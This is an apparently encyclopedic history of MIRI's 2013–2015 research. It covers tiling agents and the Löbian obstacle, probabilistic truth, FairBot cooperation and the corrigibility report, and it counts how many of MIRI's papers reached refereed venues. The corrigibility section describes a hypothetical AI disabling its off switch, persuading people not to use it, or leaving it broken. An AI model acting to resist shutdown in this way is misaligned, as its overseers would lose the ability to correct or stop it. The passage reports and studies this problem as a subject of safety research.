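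MIRI held five more workshops in 2013. Twelve people came to the one in April, though only five stayed for all three weeks. The other four workshops lasted a week each and had between 8 and 13 participants, and MIRI had expected them to cost about $5,000 each. Of the year's 35 participants, 15 had a doctorate and three held a faculty post of assistant professor or above. Almost all were under 30 and had published little. MIRI saw their inexperience as a weakness, partly because experienced researchers would know more about writing up results for peer review. One participant, Nate Soares, had learned enough mathematics to attend by studying textbooks that MIRI recommended on its website. He later wrote or co-wrote many of the reports.

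In Open Philanthropy's *conversation about MIRI strategy*, from October 2013, a participant from MIRI explained the move from strategy to technical work by saying that nobody else was going to do the technical work and that some insights into strategy would come only from trying it.

### Twenty-eight numbered reports

MIRI lists 28 numbered technical reports from 2013 to 2015. Most are mathematical, but the series also includes Katja Grace's studies of two earlier attempts to manage dangerous technologies, one in genetics and one in nuclear physics.

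The first report, the 93-page "Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics", is also mostly prose. Yudkowsky treated the speed of an intelligence explosion as an economic question about returns. He looked for evidence in the growth of our ancestors' brains, the history of computer chips and the progress of chess programs, and wanted someone to build a model that could rule out some of the answers. In April 2013 the report was waiting for volunteer proofreaders, and Muehlhauser called the shortage of them the institute's biggest bottleneck.

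MIRI could publish its mathematical reports very quickly. Its *7 new technical reports and a new paper* (2013), dated 31 December, announced seven short reports on progress made at that month's workshop. In its list of reports, MIRI numbers five of them and calls the other two "brief technical notes". The two longer papers that started much of this work, on "tiling agents" and on the definability of truth, have no number, and MIRI still lists both as drafts.

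Short reports were usually written for readers who had followed the work so far. In *Tiling agents in causal graphs*, Soares (2014) began by citing a proof from another paper, then adapted it to causal graphs, which are diagrams of what influences what. For context, readers went to LessWrong, where Benya Fallenstein, one of the most active workshop participants, explained how the seven December reports fitted together. MIRI also used the blog to save its researchers' time. The tiling paper had taken them about two months, so for a later problem Yudkowsky posted his rough thoughts in a Facebook group, and Rob Bensinger and others turned them into LessWrong posts.

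### The Löbian obstacle

"Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle" (2013), by Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, returned to the problem, raised in CFAI, of how an AI could rewrite itself many times and keep its goals. Yudkowsky's 2008 chapter had suggested proving each change safe but had not worked out how, and the new paper tried to do so. An agent "tiles" if it will approve the construction of agents very like itself, which can then do the same, like a repeating pattern of tiles.

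In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, the LessWrong post that released the draft in June 2013, Yudkowsky explained why he wanted proofs. Testing leaves some chance of disaster each time an AI rewrites itself. If that chance is 0.1%, the probability of getting through 1,000 rewrites safely is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. A proof's axioms might be false, but that is a single risk that does not grow with each rewrite.

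The simplest agent in the paper has a goal, G, and a formal proof system, T. T could be the standard axioms of arithmetic plus a description of the agent's surroundings. The agent takes an action only after proving in T that the action will achieve G. Suppose the agent is considering a faster successor with the same goal, proof system and rule.

1. The agent can read the successor's code, so it can prove that the successor will take an action b only if T proves "b achieves G".
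2. Before it builds the successor, the agent has to prove that whatever the successor does will achieve G.
3. It therefore needs to get from "T proves that b achieves G" to "b achieves G". It does not know which actions the successor will choose, so it needs a general proof, in T, that whatever T proves is true.

The agent cannot find that general proof, because of a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. Write □φ for "T proves φ", where φ is any statement. The theorem is:

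If T proves □φ → φ, then T proves φ.

In other words, T can prove "if T proves this, it is true" only about statements that it can prove anyway. If T proved that any proof of 0 = 1 would be reliable, T would also prove 0 = 1. A system that proved that all its own proofs were reliable would therefore be useless, because from 0 = 1 it could prove anything.

The proof of Löb's theorem uses a statement ψ that amounts to "if T proves this statement, then φ". Assume that T proves □φ → φ. The following argument can then be carried out in T. Suppose that T proves ψ. Then T proves □ψ → φ, which is what ψ amounts to. T also proves □ψ, because whenever T proves a statement, it also proves that the statement is provable. T therefore proves φ, so φ holds by the assumption. This shows that if T proves ψ, then φ, which is ψ itself. Since T has now proved ψ, it also proves □ψ, and φ follows.

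The agent relies on T by acting on every proof it finds, but it cannot prove in general that what T proves is true. In *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness*, the mathematician Nik Weaver (2013) described a machine that knows another machine has proved a statement but cannot act on the statement until it has fetched the proof and checked it line by line. An agent cannot check its successor's proofs this way because they do not exist yet.

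One partial solution is to give each generation a weaker proof system. T₁ is T plus the axiom that whatever T proves is true, T₂ is T₁ plus the same axiom about T₁, and so on. Löb's theorem allows this because each added axiom covers only the system below. An agent that starts with T₁₀ can approve a successor that uses T₉, which can approve one that uses T₈. The eleventh agent uses T and cannot approve any successor. Designers could start from T₁₀₀₀₀₀₀ instead, but each successor, though meant as an improvement, would still be able to prove less than the agent that built it.

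Fallenstein looked for ways to reduce this loss. One December report describes an infinite sequence of systems in which each proves that the next is consistent, so the descent never has to end. However, a consistent system can still prove false statements, so proof of consistency is not enough for the agent. Another method, "parametric polymorphism", lets every generation use the same system but slightly weakens what an agent may conclude from its successor's proofs.

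An agent can also trust its successors too much. In "The Procrastination Paradox", one of the brief notes from December, Yudkowsky imagined an agent whose goal is that someone eventually presses a button. If the agent can prove that its successor will make sure this happens, it doesn't need to press the button itself. Each successor reasons the same way about the next, so none of them ever presses the button.

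Weaver thought designers could easily handle the simplest trust problems by changing the conditions under which a machine may act. He also proposed formal systems that, in a certain sense, verify their own soundness. He gave a tutorial on this on the first day of the December workshop, and Fallenstein responded on LessWrong. Within about six months, Yudkowsky and Herreshoff had received a full paper in reply from a mathematician outside the institute. That is more attention than most referees give, though Weaver was proposing an alternative and did not certify that every proof in their draft was correct.

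Other readers doubted that the problem mattered. In the thread below Yudkowsky's announcement, a commenter said that one might as well model self-improving AI as the Chinese economy. The commenter argued that there were so many possible models, perhaps 10¹⁰, that work on any one of them would probably be irrelevant to a real AI. Yudkowsky replied that he would also be interested in a study of how an economy could preserve its basic values while building another economy. A formal model lets people say exactly what it cannot do, and the paper itself states that its methods break down for agents that reason with probabilities. This is a good reason to start with some model, but it does not settle whether the money would have done more good elsewhere, which was also part of the commenter's complaint.

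Some critics had not understood the obstacle. In one exchange, *Here's a concrete way you could try to get stable self-modification*, a critic suggested accepting only changes that come with a proof of safety. Someone replied that this was the "obvious" strategy MIRI had started from, and conceded that MIRI might not have explained itself clearly enough.

Later work partly supports the doubters. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) reports that Stuart Armstrong of the Future of Humanity Institute noted in 2013 that the obstacle does not apply to agents that reason probabilistically. Armstrong did not prove that such agents would tile, and the 2025 paper sketches some basic results of that kind. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) argues that the logical version is a wider problem, because standard logics of knowledge and belief, which underlie most models of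 agents in game theory, computer science and philosophy, become inconsistent for the same reason. It offers two logics that avoid this inconsistency.

### "Definability of 'Truth' in Probabilistic Logic"

The paper from the November 2012 workshop concerns Alfred Tarski's theorem, proved in the 1930s, that a consistent formal language able to express arithmetic cannot define truth for its own sentences. If it could, it would contain a version of "this sentence is false", which is true if and only if it is false. MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013) described the new result as a "loophole" in Tarski's theorem.

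Christiano and his co-authors replaced truth with probability. They wanted a function, P, that gives every sentence a probability, including sentences about P. They also wanted P to be right about itself in the following sense, where a and b are any two fractions:

If a < P(φ) < b, then P("a < P(φ) < b") = 1.

This avoids the paradox by leaving out exact values. Suppose a sentence says "P gives this sentence a probability below 30%". If P gave it less than 30%, P would give 100% to the claim that it did, which is the sentence itself. If P gave it more than 30%, P would give 100% to that fact, which contradicts the sentence, so the sentence would get 0%. Both cases are contradictory, so P must give it exactly 30%. P can give 100% to the claim that the value lies between 29.99% and 30.01%, or within any narrower range around 30%, but not to the claim that it is exactly 30%, because P gives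 a 30% chance that the value is slightly lower.

The authors used a fixed-point theorem to prove that some P can do this for all sentences at once, but their proof does not show how to calculate P. Yudkowsky also warned that the result did not remove the Löbian obstacle, since nobody had shown how a self-modifying agent could use the result.

On 22 March 2013, MIRI posted the draft that drew Gowers's quick comment, and other outsiders soon began checking it. John Baez, a mathematical physicist, wrote about it on Google+ and then at greater length on his blog, and later attended the December workshop. On LessWrong, a reader pointed out that the main theorem was trivial as stated, because a P that gave every sentence either 0 or 1 would satisfy it. Fallenstein found that the proof was sound and established something stronger. The authors had left out a prime mark, so the theorem as written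 covered only sentences that do not mention P. Christiano thanked the reader, promised a corrected version, and adopted a cleaner argument that Fallenstein suggested for part of the proof.

This is among the best evidence that public review could work for MIRI's mathematics. The critics knew the subject and read the proof, and an author changed the text. The precise claim made review easier because the critics did not first have to agree on what "unfriendly" or "recursivity" meant. However, Christiano posted each revision at the same web address, so later readers could not tell which version a comment referred to.

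He presented the work at Harvard in October 2013, and MIRI's *Probabilistic Metamathematics and the Definability of Truth* (2013) includes a video of the talk. Readers were still working through the draft in August 2014. That month, the host of a workshop in Seattle wrote *Meditations on Löb's theorem and probabilistic logic*, having first taken notes on the draft more than a year earlier.

### Cooperation between programs that read each other's code

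Löb's theorem is an obstacle to self-trust, but it also has a constructive use. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Suppose each player earns 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector earns 3 and the other player earns nothing. Each player earns 1 more by defecting, whatever the other does, so two rational players who meet only once are supposed to defect.

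The result can change if the players are programs that can read each other's code before choosing. In 2004 the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz called a stable pair of such programs a "program equilibrium". In a simple example, both players submit the same program, which cooperates only with exact copies of itself. This approach is fragile, because two programmers who have the same idea but name a variable differently will write programs that defect against each other.

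"Robust Cooperation on the Prisoner's Dilemma", by Patrick LaVictoire, Fallenstein and the four participants in the 2012 workshop, uses proofs to avoid this. Their program FairBot searches for a proof that its opponent will cooperate with it, cooperates if it finds one, and otherwise defects. Two FairBots cooperate with each other, even though each one's choice depends on the other's. If there is a proof that both cooperate, each will find that the other cooperates, and so both will cooperate. This argument can be formalized in the proof system, so the system proves "if it is provable that both cooperate, then both cooperate". By Löb's theorem, it therefore proves that both cooperate. Both programs find the proof and earn 2.

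The two FairBots need not have the same code. If the proof system proves only true statements, an opponent cannot exploit FairBot, because FairBot cooperates only when it has a proof that the opponent will too. However, FairBot also cooperates with a program that cooperates with everyone, even though defecting would earn it 3. The paper's PrudentBot defects against that program and still cooperates with FairBot, but one of its checks needs a slightly stronger proof system.

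FairBot can search through proofs without limit, which no real program can do. In 2016, Andrew Critch proved a version of the result for programs with limited resources. The original result shows that programs with different code can in principle cooperate, and its argument is short enough for a game theorist to check without caring about superintelligence.

### "Corrigibility" and the 2014 research agenda

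MIRI's *2013 in review strategic and expository research* (2014) explained that the institute hoped to turn philosophical problems into mathematical ones, and then those into engineering problems. "Corrigibility" (report 2014–6), by Soares, Fallenstein, Yudkowsky and Armstrong, tried to turn the problem of the off switch into a mathematical one. It calls an AI corrigible if it cooperates when its makers try to correct it or shut it down. CFAI had dealt with the same problem in its own vocabulary, while the 2014 report uses utility functions, which assign a number to each outcome according to how much the agent wants it.

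Suppose a robot expects 100 units of utility if it keeps working and 0 if someone switches it off. It has a reason to disable the switch or talk people out of using it. If the designers make shutdown worth 150, it has a reason to press the switch itself. Armstrong's proposal, "utility indifference", adds just enough utility when someone presses the switch to make the two outcomes equal. Here the bonus is 100, so the robot gains nothing by interfering.

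The robot also gains nothing by maintaining the switch. If the switch breaks and repairing it would reduce the robot's total from 100 units to 99, the robot will leave it broken. For the same reason, it will not put a switch in any other machines it builds. The report lists what a corrigible agent should do, including preserving its own switch and passing on its corrigibility to those machines, but finds no proposal that meets every requirement. Yudkowsky wrote, in a message reproduced in Soares's (2016) *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent MIRI Papers*, that Armstrong's first version had "completely failed to work" but was still a lot of conceptual progress. It showed the next researcher exactly what had to be fixed.

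Soares and Fallenstein brought the separate problems together in "Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests: A Technical Research Agenda", report 2014–8. They asked how to build an agent that reliably pursues the goals it has, how to make it accept correction if those goals are wrong, and how to give it the right ones. Most of the agenda concerns reliability, including the Löbian obstacle and the decision theory work that had started on LessWrong.

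Another topic is "logical uncertainty". Ordinary probability theory assumes that a reasoner knows everything that follows from its beliefs. The millionth digit of π follows from the definition of π, so the theory requires the reasoner to give each possible digit a probability of either 0 or 1. But someone who has not calculated the digit would sensibly give each of the ten possibilities a probability of 10%. An AI is in the same position when it reasons about the output of a long computation, including its own.

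The agenda also explains the order of the series. "Corrigibility" and the decision theory report came just before it, and the first four reports of 2015 covered logical uncertainty, trust in successors, models of the world and value learning. The fifth was an annotated bibliography. Together, the reports let newcomers start learning the subject without reading hundreds of blog posts. A research survey for people seeking grants thanked Soares and MIRI for the agenda in its acknowledgements.

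Soares later explained that MIRI's researchers chose problems by imagining they had a computer the size of Jupiter and looking for what they still would not know how to do when designing a safe AI. Yudkowsky had made a similar point in 2013, arguing that someone who cannot say how to play perfect chess with unlimited computing power does not understand the game well enough to write a program for a real computer. The analogy is weakened by the fact that programmers who knew how to play chess in theory still had to find quite different methods in practice. Soares accepted that advanced AI would almost certainly not be based on logic, but said that MIRI used logic because it was the best tool available for reasoning about what programs do.

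### Getting the reports into conferences

This work did not suit any one group of referees. A logician would know Löb's theorem and might see only an odd application of it. A game theorist could follow FairBot but might not care about an AI that rewrites itself. Many AI researchers would look for a program they could run, but these agents could search for proofs forever. The leading researchers Muehlhauser approached most often complained that the work was too informal, or too unclear to be worth the effort of understanding. Soares thought such problems were often "an awkward fit for academia", and saw this as a reason for a nonprofit to work on them.

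Mathematicians could solve MIRI's problems without sharing its concerns, but those concerns determined which results were worth having. Muehlhauser said that people who had a mathematics journal in mind could work all day on something very close to Friendly AI and produce nothing useful for it. But he had found earlier academic work related to every problem Yudkowsky had described, such as Jürgen Schmidhuber's work on self-improving programs. He concluded that researchers could present their results in a mainstream field's terms if they chose to.

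By the end of 2015 several had done so. The table gives the main examples from MIRI's list.

| Work | Earlier form | Venue by 2015 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Robust Cooperation" | Draft, 2013 | AAAI 2014 workshop on multi-agent interaction | New title |
| "Problems of Self-Reference in Self-Improving Space-Time Embedded Intelligence" | None listed | AGI 2014 proceedings | None listed |
| "Corrigibility" | Report 2014–6 | AAAI 2015 workshop on ethics and AI | None listed |
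| "Toward Idealized Decision Theory" | Report 2014–7 | AGI 2015 proceedings | Abridged, new title |
| "Reflective Oracles" | Report 2015–7 | LORI 2015 proceedings | Abridged, new title |
| "Reflective Variants of Solomonoff Induction and AIXI" | Report 2015–8 | AGI 2015 proceedings | None listed |
| "Proof-Producing Reflection for HOL" | None listed | Interactive Theorem Proving 2015 proceedings | None listed |

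The new titles suggest how the authors adapted their reports for conferences and workshops. "Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings", the conference version of the decision theory report, covers only logical counterfactuals, one of the report's two main topics. "Program Equilibrium in the Prisoner's Dilemma via Löb's Theorem", the workshop title of "Robust Cooperation", begins with the name of an established topic, program equilibrium.

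"Reflective Oracles", by Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Christiano, was a natural fit for LORI, a conference on logic, rationality and interaction. Players in a game have to predict one another, and each prediction depends on the others. The paper gives the players an oracle that answers whether the probability of some choice is above or below a given number. If the two are exactly equal, the oracle may answer at random, much as P could not be certain of exactly 30%. Players who consult it can reach a Nash equilibrium, in which nobody gains by changing strategy alone. The report's original title presented this as a foundation for "classical game theory", which became "game theory in artificial intelligence" in the LORI title.

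Fallenstein's paper with Ramana Kumar, a major contributor to the theorem-proving software HOL, took the work on self-trust furthest into an established field. They implemented a form of reflection in HOL, so specialists in such software could judge the paper as theorem proving. A reviewer whom Open Philanthropy later asked to assess the paper found only "brief allusions" to AI safety, the motive for the work. The method they implemented, which is related to parametric polymorphism, had already passed peer review for AGI 2014. MIRI lists no workshop, conference or journal version of "Tiling Agents" or "Definability of 'Truth'".

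## A count of what reached refereed venues, and how long it took

Conference papers were a minority of what MIRI wrote. Its online publication list has 84 articles and reports for 2001 to 2015. By the end of 2015, 41 of them had appeared only as the institute's own reports, working papers, drafts or notes. Ten had appeared in a journal or magazine, all in 2012 or later.

The table counts each entry once, in the most strongly refereed form it had reached by the end of 2015, so a report that had become a conference paper by then counts as a conference paper. The rows use the year MIRI lists for each entry. This is usually the year of the first version, so a 2013 report that a journal published in 2014 is in the 2013 row. The last row counts the same 84 entries but includes later publication. The table leaves out books, which MIRI lists in a separate section.

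| Filed under | Journal or magazine | Book chapter | Conference | Workshop | arXiv only | Self-issued only | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2001–2009 | 0 | 3 | 4 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 10 |
| 2010–2011 | 0 | 0 | 7 | 0 | 1 | 5 | 13 |
| 2012 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 8 |
| 2013 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 16 | 22 |
| 2014 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 8 | 17 |
| 2015 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 8 | 14 |
| Total by end of 2015 | 10 | 7 | 19 | 3 | 4 | 41 | 84 |
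| Total with later publication | 10 | 9 | 20 | 3 | 3 | 39 | 84 |

Journals, book chapters and conferences account for 36 of the 84 entries (43%). Their share fell from 65% of the entries up to 2012 (20 of 31) to 30% of those from 2013 to 2015 (16 of 53), even though MIRI had turned to mathematics, where referees have clearer standards to apply.

Part of the fall comes from the seven short, self-issued reports that followed the December 2013 workshop. Without them, the later share is still only 35%. Only five of the 28 numbered technical reports had appeared at an outside venue by the end of 2015, and three more did so afterwards. MIRI lists no outside version of the other 20.

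The early conference papers were often slight. "Machine Ethics and Superintelligence", from 2009, takes up three pages of its proceedings. The *AI risk bibliography (draft)*, posted in 2012, describes Shulman and Armstrong's paper on arms control as an extended abstract. The 2015 paper on reflection in HOL was much harder to get past reviewers, yet it also counts as one conference paper. The share of work that reached outside venues fell, but the best of the work that did reach them probably faced stricter review than before.

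### How complete the list is

The totals agree fairly well with what the institute reported at the time. The Singularity Institute's *December 2012 Newsletter* (2012) mentioned "30+ research papers", and MIRI's list has 31 entries up to that year. MIRI's *2014 review* (2015) counted 14 technical papers or reports and five papers on strategy, 19 in all, against 17 in the table. One of the 14 was a series of blog posts, which the publication list omits. The list also dates three others to 2013 or 2015 and includes two papers for 2014 that the review did not count. The totals are therefore more reliable than the figures for single years.

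The list also includes one work twice. "Robust Cooperation" appears as an arXiv paper and again, under its workshop title, as a workshop paper. Merging the two entries would leave 83 works, with one fewer in the arXiv column.

A bigger difficulty is that MIRI compiled the list in retrospect. It starts in 2001, so it leaves out "Coding a Transhuman AI", which Timelines includes among Yudkowsky's early documents on designing a superhuman AI. It also omits some conference papers, including one that Daniel Dewey, a research associate, published at the 2012 AGI conference and one that Sotala gave at ECAP in 2009, although it includes his 2010 ECAP paper. If MIRI later dropped other minor papers from its first decade, the early share of refereed work looks higher than it was.

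Blog posts are by far the largest omission. Malo Bourgon (2016) reports in *2015 in review* that MIRI's researchers and collaborators wrote 139 top-level posts on the Intelligent Agent Foundations Forum in 2015, about ten for every entry the list has for that year. MIRI estimated that each in-depth analysis post in 2013 took between 10 and 60 hours of staff time. It published nine of those that year, along with 14 shorter analyses and 16 interviews with experts. Including posts in the count would put the refereed share at a few per cent, although some of them, such as the interviews, would not normally be refereed.

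In the other direction, the list credits MIRI with work by people it did not employ. "Racing to the Precipice" first came out as a technical report of the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford. Hibbard's two 2012 conference papers are included because he was a research associate. Sotala joined the staff in late 2012, but the *AI risk bibliography (draft)* shows that the *International Journal of Machine Consciousness* was already due to print one of his papers that spring. Counting associates' work is normal for research institutes, but it means that MIRI's own staff published fewer refereed papers than the table suggests.

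### The ten journal articles

Five of the ten journal articles have at least one author from FHI. Bostrom co-wrote four of them and Stuart Armstrong two, with "Racing to the Precipice" counted for both. Their Oxford address helped with editors, as did Bostrom's long record of journal papers.

Two of the ten are short opinion pieces. "Why We Need Friendly AI", by Muehlhauser and Bostrom, is six pages long and appeared in *Think*. Muehlhauser and Hibbard published the other, a three-page piece, in 2014 in *Communications of the ACM*, the magazine where Muehlhauser had feared a rejection.

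Two more are not about alignment. Shulman and Bostrom's "Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement" is about how far parents might raise their children's intelligence by choosing among embryos. Sotala and Harri Valpola's "Coalescing Minds" is about ways of joining several human minds.

These groups overlap, because Bostrom co-wrote one of the opinion pieces and the paper on embryos. Three articles belong to none of them:

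- "Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds" (2012), by Sotala
- "Safety Engineering for Artificial General Intelligence" (2013), by Yampolskiy and Fox
- "Responses to Catastrophic AGI Risk" (2014), by Sotala and Yampolskiy

The first lists ways digital minds could outdo human ones, which is more a reason to worry about alignment than a contribution to it. That leaves two full-length journal articles on how to make advanced AI safe that were written without FHI. Yampolskiy, of the University of Louisville, was an author of both.

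None of the ten came out of the mathematical programme, and Yudkowsky wrote none of them. The institute was best known for its work on Friendly AI, timeless decision theory and the Löbian obstacle, but by the end of 2015 no journal had published any of that work under the names of the people who began it.

### The 2011 remark and the 2012 forecast

In 2011, before he worked at the institute, Muehlhauser wrote a LessWrong post about how to get into philosophy journals. In it, he remarked that the institute had no publications in established peer-reviewed journals, unlike almost every other research institute that had existed for ten years. MIRI's list confirms this, with three book chapters and nine conference papers up to that point but nothing from a journal.

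Journals sometimes accepted work on the subject. The *AI risk bibliography (draft)* lists J. Storrs Hall's analysis "Self-improving AI", published in *Minds and Machines* in 2007, and the philosopher David Chalmers's long article on the singularity, published in the *Journal of Consciousness Studies* in 2010. Shulman and Bostrom's "How Hard Is Artificial Intelligence?" appeared in the *Journal of Consciousness Studies* in 2012 and is one of the institute's first three journal articles. A shortage of willing journals therefore does not fully explain the institute's lack of journal papers before 2012.

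In 2012 Muehlhauser forecast, again on LessWrong, that the institute's research fellows and associates would publish more peer-reviewed work that year than in all earlier years combined. He counted five publications up to 2011 and eight forthcoming.

Of the eight publications Muehlhauser forecast for 2012, three came out that year, by the dates on MIRI's list. Four are dated 2013, including three chapters in *Singularity Hypotheses* that MIRI notes were written in 2011 and 2012. The eighth, Bostrom and Yudkowsky's chapter on the ethics of AI, came out in 2014. Muehlhauser later updated his post and blamed delays in academic publishing. His new total for 2012 was still eight, because four conference papers he had not forecast replaced the four late book chapters, but it includes a journal article that MIRI's list dates to 2013. Counting staff but not associates, he had hoped for a tie at four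 and got it, although three of the four papers were by Sotala, who was hired only late that year.

Whether the forecast came true depends on what counts as peer review. The five earlier publications Muehlhauser counted were three book chapters and two papers from the 2011 AGI conference. He left out the nine papers given at the computing and philosophy conferences in 2009 and 2010. If those count, the institute had 14 refereed or lightly refereed publications up to 2011, well above the table's six for 2012. His stricter rule is defensible, given how short some of the nine were, but it also made the improvement look larger.

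The updated post named another paper as forthcoming in 2013. In it, Shulman asked whether people could use untrustworthy brain emulations to make trustworthy ones. Muehlhauser expected it to appear in the *Journal of Experimental & Theoretical Artificial Intelligence*, but MIRI's list doesn't include it. The journal may have turned it down, or Shulman may have withdrawn it or never finished it.

The same uncertainty applies to all 41 self-issued entries, because a paper rejected by three journals would look the same as one never submitted. The little direct evidence suggests few submissions more than many rejections. In its review of 2013, MIRI named four strategy papers that it had aimed at journals. Two had been published and two were under consideration, and all four are now on the list as journal articles. Muehlhauser's *Reasons for SIAI to not publish in mainstream journals* also shows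 that avoiding journals was partly a choice. But four successes are too few to give an acceptance rate, and MIRI may have tried other journals first.

### From report to publication

The table gives the interval between a work's first public version and its publication elsewhere.

| Work | First public version | Outside publication | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Levels of Organization in General Intelligence" | Draft, April 2002 | Book chapter, 2007 | About 5 years |
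| "Responses to Catastrophic AGI Risk" | Report, July 2013 | Journal, December 2014 | 17 months |
| "Racing to the Precipice" | FHI report, 2013 | Journal, online in 2015 | About 2 years |
| "Toward Idealized Decision Theory" | Report, 2014 | Conference, 2015 | About a year or less |
| The research agenda | Report, 2014 | Book chapter, 2017 | About 3 years |
| "The Value Learning Problem" | Report, January 2015 | Book chapter, 2018 | About 3 years |
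| "Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty and the Benford Test" | Report, 2015 | Conference, 2016 | About a year |

Conferences were the quickest, as expected given their fixed deadlines, and books were the slowest. Journal dates can be off by a year, because many journals put an article online before they assign it to an issue. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's *Racing to the precipice* went online in 2015 but belongs to a 2016 issue of *AI & Society*.

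Preparing the survey "Responses to Catastrophic AGI Risk" for formal publication took time and temporarily limited access to it. In November 2012 Sotala, Yampolskiy and Muehlhauser, in *[draft] Responses to Catastrophic AGI Risk*, invited comments on LessWrong for one week. They planned to send the survey to the editors of a sequel to *Singularity Hypotheses*. Sotala then hid the draft in case future publishers disliked having early versions in circulation.

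Eight months later the survey came out as a MIRI technical report, now without Muehlhauser as an author. Sotala announced the report, Sotala and Yampolskiy (2013), on his website in *Responses to Catastrophic AGI Risk*, where he called it the paper he was proudest of. The survey was then published in *Physica Scripta*, a journal that belongs to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences and mainly publishes physics. The journal received the manuscript on 15 April 2014, accepted it on 13 November and published it on 19 December. Of the 17 months between the report and journal publication, nine passed before the journal received the manuscript and eight passed afterward.

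Even so, the delay left one survey out of date when it appeared. In a footnote to *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk* (2015), Sotala and Yampolskiy explained that the publication schedule had left them no time to take proper account of Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), the most important recent work on the subject.

*Physica Scripta* labelled the article an "Invited Comment", so an editor had probably asked for it, and its publication doesn't clearly show that an unknown paper could win over sceptical referees. In 2015 the journal published a formal correction to 33 items in the reference list, with its own date and citation. MIRI's website had not offered readers this kind of record, and when Christiano corrected the draft on the definability of truth, he replaced the file.

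The planned sequel, or at least a successor in the same Springer series, appeared in 2017 as *The Technological Singularity*. It has two chapters by Sotala and Yampolskiy, one on risks and one on responses, and it also contains MIRI's research agenda. By then MIRI had changed "Aligning Superintelligence" in the agenda's title to "Agent Foundations". Bourgon explained that MIRI wanted to make clear that this was one approach among several. Jessica Taylor and three colleagues had written a second agenda in 2016, on systems built with machine learning, so the agenda in the book was the older of the two.

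"The Value Learning Problem" took a similar time, in two steps. It is about how a system could learn what to value from examples that people have labelled. MIRI announced the report in January 2015, and by May 2016 a workshop at IJCAI, a large AI conference, had accepted a revised version. It became a book chapter in 2018.

Publishing without referees removed one cause of delay, but some of the longest delays came before the ideas were written up. According to MIRI, Yudkowsky had worked out timeless decision theory by about 2005, but he did not write it up in any detail until 2009 and 2010. The 2013 paper on tiling agents, which he wrote with Herreshoff, included a method from work Yudkowsky had done between 2003 and 2009.

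Slow publishing also explains little of the table. At the end of 2015, 45 entries were self-issued or on arXiv alone. If most of them had been awaiting publication, they would have come out by now. According to MIRI's list, only three have: the agenda, "The Value Learning Problem" and the paper on asymptotic logical uncertainty.

### Journal papers after 2015

A count that stops in 2015 misses research that MIRI had done by then but not yet published. Bourgon sorted the year's papers by when the research took place. On the research agenda's topics, he found only two pieces of 2015 research published that same year, both in conference proceedings. Several others appeared in 2016, two of them at the Conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence, a long-established meeting with stricter selection than the workshops MIRI had used before.

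The first journal article from the mathematical programme took longer. In it, Andrew Critch extended the FairBot result to programs with limited resources. Bourgon dates the result to 2015, and Critch posted it on arXiv in February 2016. The *Journal of Symbolic Logic* published it in 2019 under a new title. Both titles mention Löb's theorem, but the new one makes it clearer to logicians that the paper generalises the theorem.

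Decision theory followed a year later. In "Cheating Death in Damascus", Nate Soares and the philosopher Ben Levinstein argued for functional decision theory, the successor to Yudkowsky's timeless theory. They had presented the paper at a workshop on formal epistemology. In its *November 2019 Newsletter*, MIRI announced that *The Journal of Philosophy* had accepted it, and added that a poll had once ranked the journal second in quality in its field. The article came out in 2020, about eleven years after Vladimir Nesov, Wei Dai and Yudkowsky worked out the main ideas behind this family of theories on LessWrong in 2009.

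These two papers weaken the claim that the subject could not pass academic review. Specialist referees in logic and philosophy accepted work that had developed directly from the institute's reports and blog posts. However, both were new papers written for those specialists, rather than the old reports themselves.

MIRI lists ten articles and reports under the years 2020 to 2025, eight of them on arXiv and two in its own series. It lists no journal, conference or workshop version of any of them. The latest report in the series, number 2025–1, is about how governments could prevent AI from causing human extinction.

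## The reasons given for and against bypassing peer review

The institute placed few papers in journals, and the best evidence of why comes from arguments on LessWrong between about 2009 and 2012, in which Luke Muehlhauser changed his mind more than once. In March 2011, before he worked for the institute, he wrote *How SIAI could publish in mainstream cognitive science journals*, which urged it to submit papers and explained how to prepare them. In April he moved to the San Francisco Bay Area, met the institute's staff, and posted *Reasons for SIAI to not publish in mainstream journals*, which gave four reasons. He still defended that position in December, in *Video Q&A with Singularity Institute Executive Director*, but in June 2012 he wrote that he no longer agreed with either the March or the April post. He was replying to a LessWrong member who had listed eleven reasons why academic papers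 are a terrible way to discuss Friendly AI but accepted that they might be worth publishing for prestige.

In the March post, Muehlhauser argued that many donors know the difference between a journal article and a conference paper, and that journal articles would make the institute look less like a cult. Short articles with references would also save its researchers from repeatedly answering the same questions. Journal articles might also attract outside researchers. He thought the philosopher Gert-Jan Lokhorst might be able to help with Friendly AI, but Lokhorst might never have heard of Yudkowsky, or might not want to risk his time on work that no journal had reviewed. A reader suggested that the main purpose of publishing should be to invite criticism, and Muehlhauser added this as a fifth reason.

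### Attention

The first reason on Muehlhauser's April list was readership. He wrote that papers on websites, such as Yudkowsky's documents and Bostrom's preprints, seemed to have attracted more attention and done more good than their counterparts in journals. Muehlhauser gave no figures, but Wei Dai said in another thread that a cryptographic design he had posted only to a mailing list and his own website had about eighty citations on Google Scholar. Below the April list, a commenter described a Rutgers University philosophy dissertation with an introduction that listed "Creating Friendly AI" as an inspiration, along with books by John Stuart Mill and John Rawls. The commenter still wanted the institute to publish in journals. Another commenter noted that Yudkowsky's two book chapters from 2008 already had more citations on Google Scholar than his much older web tutorial on Bayesian reasoning.

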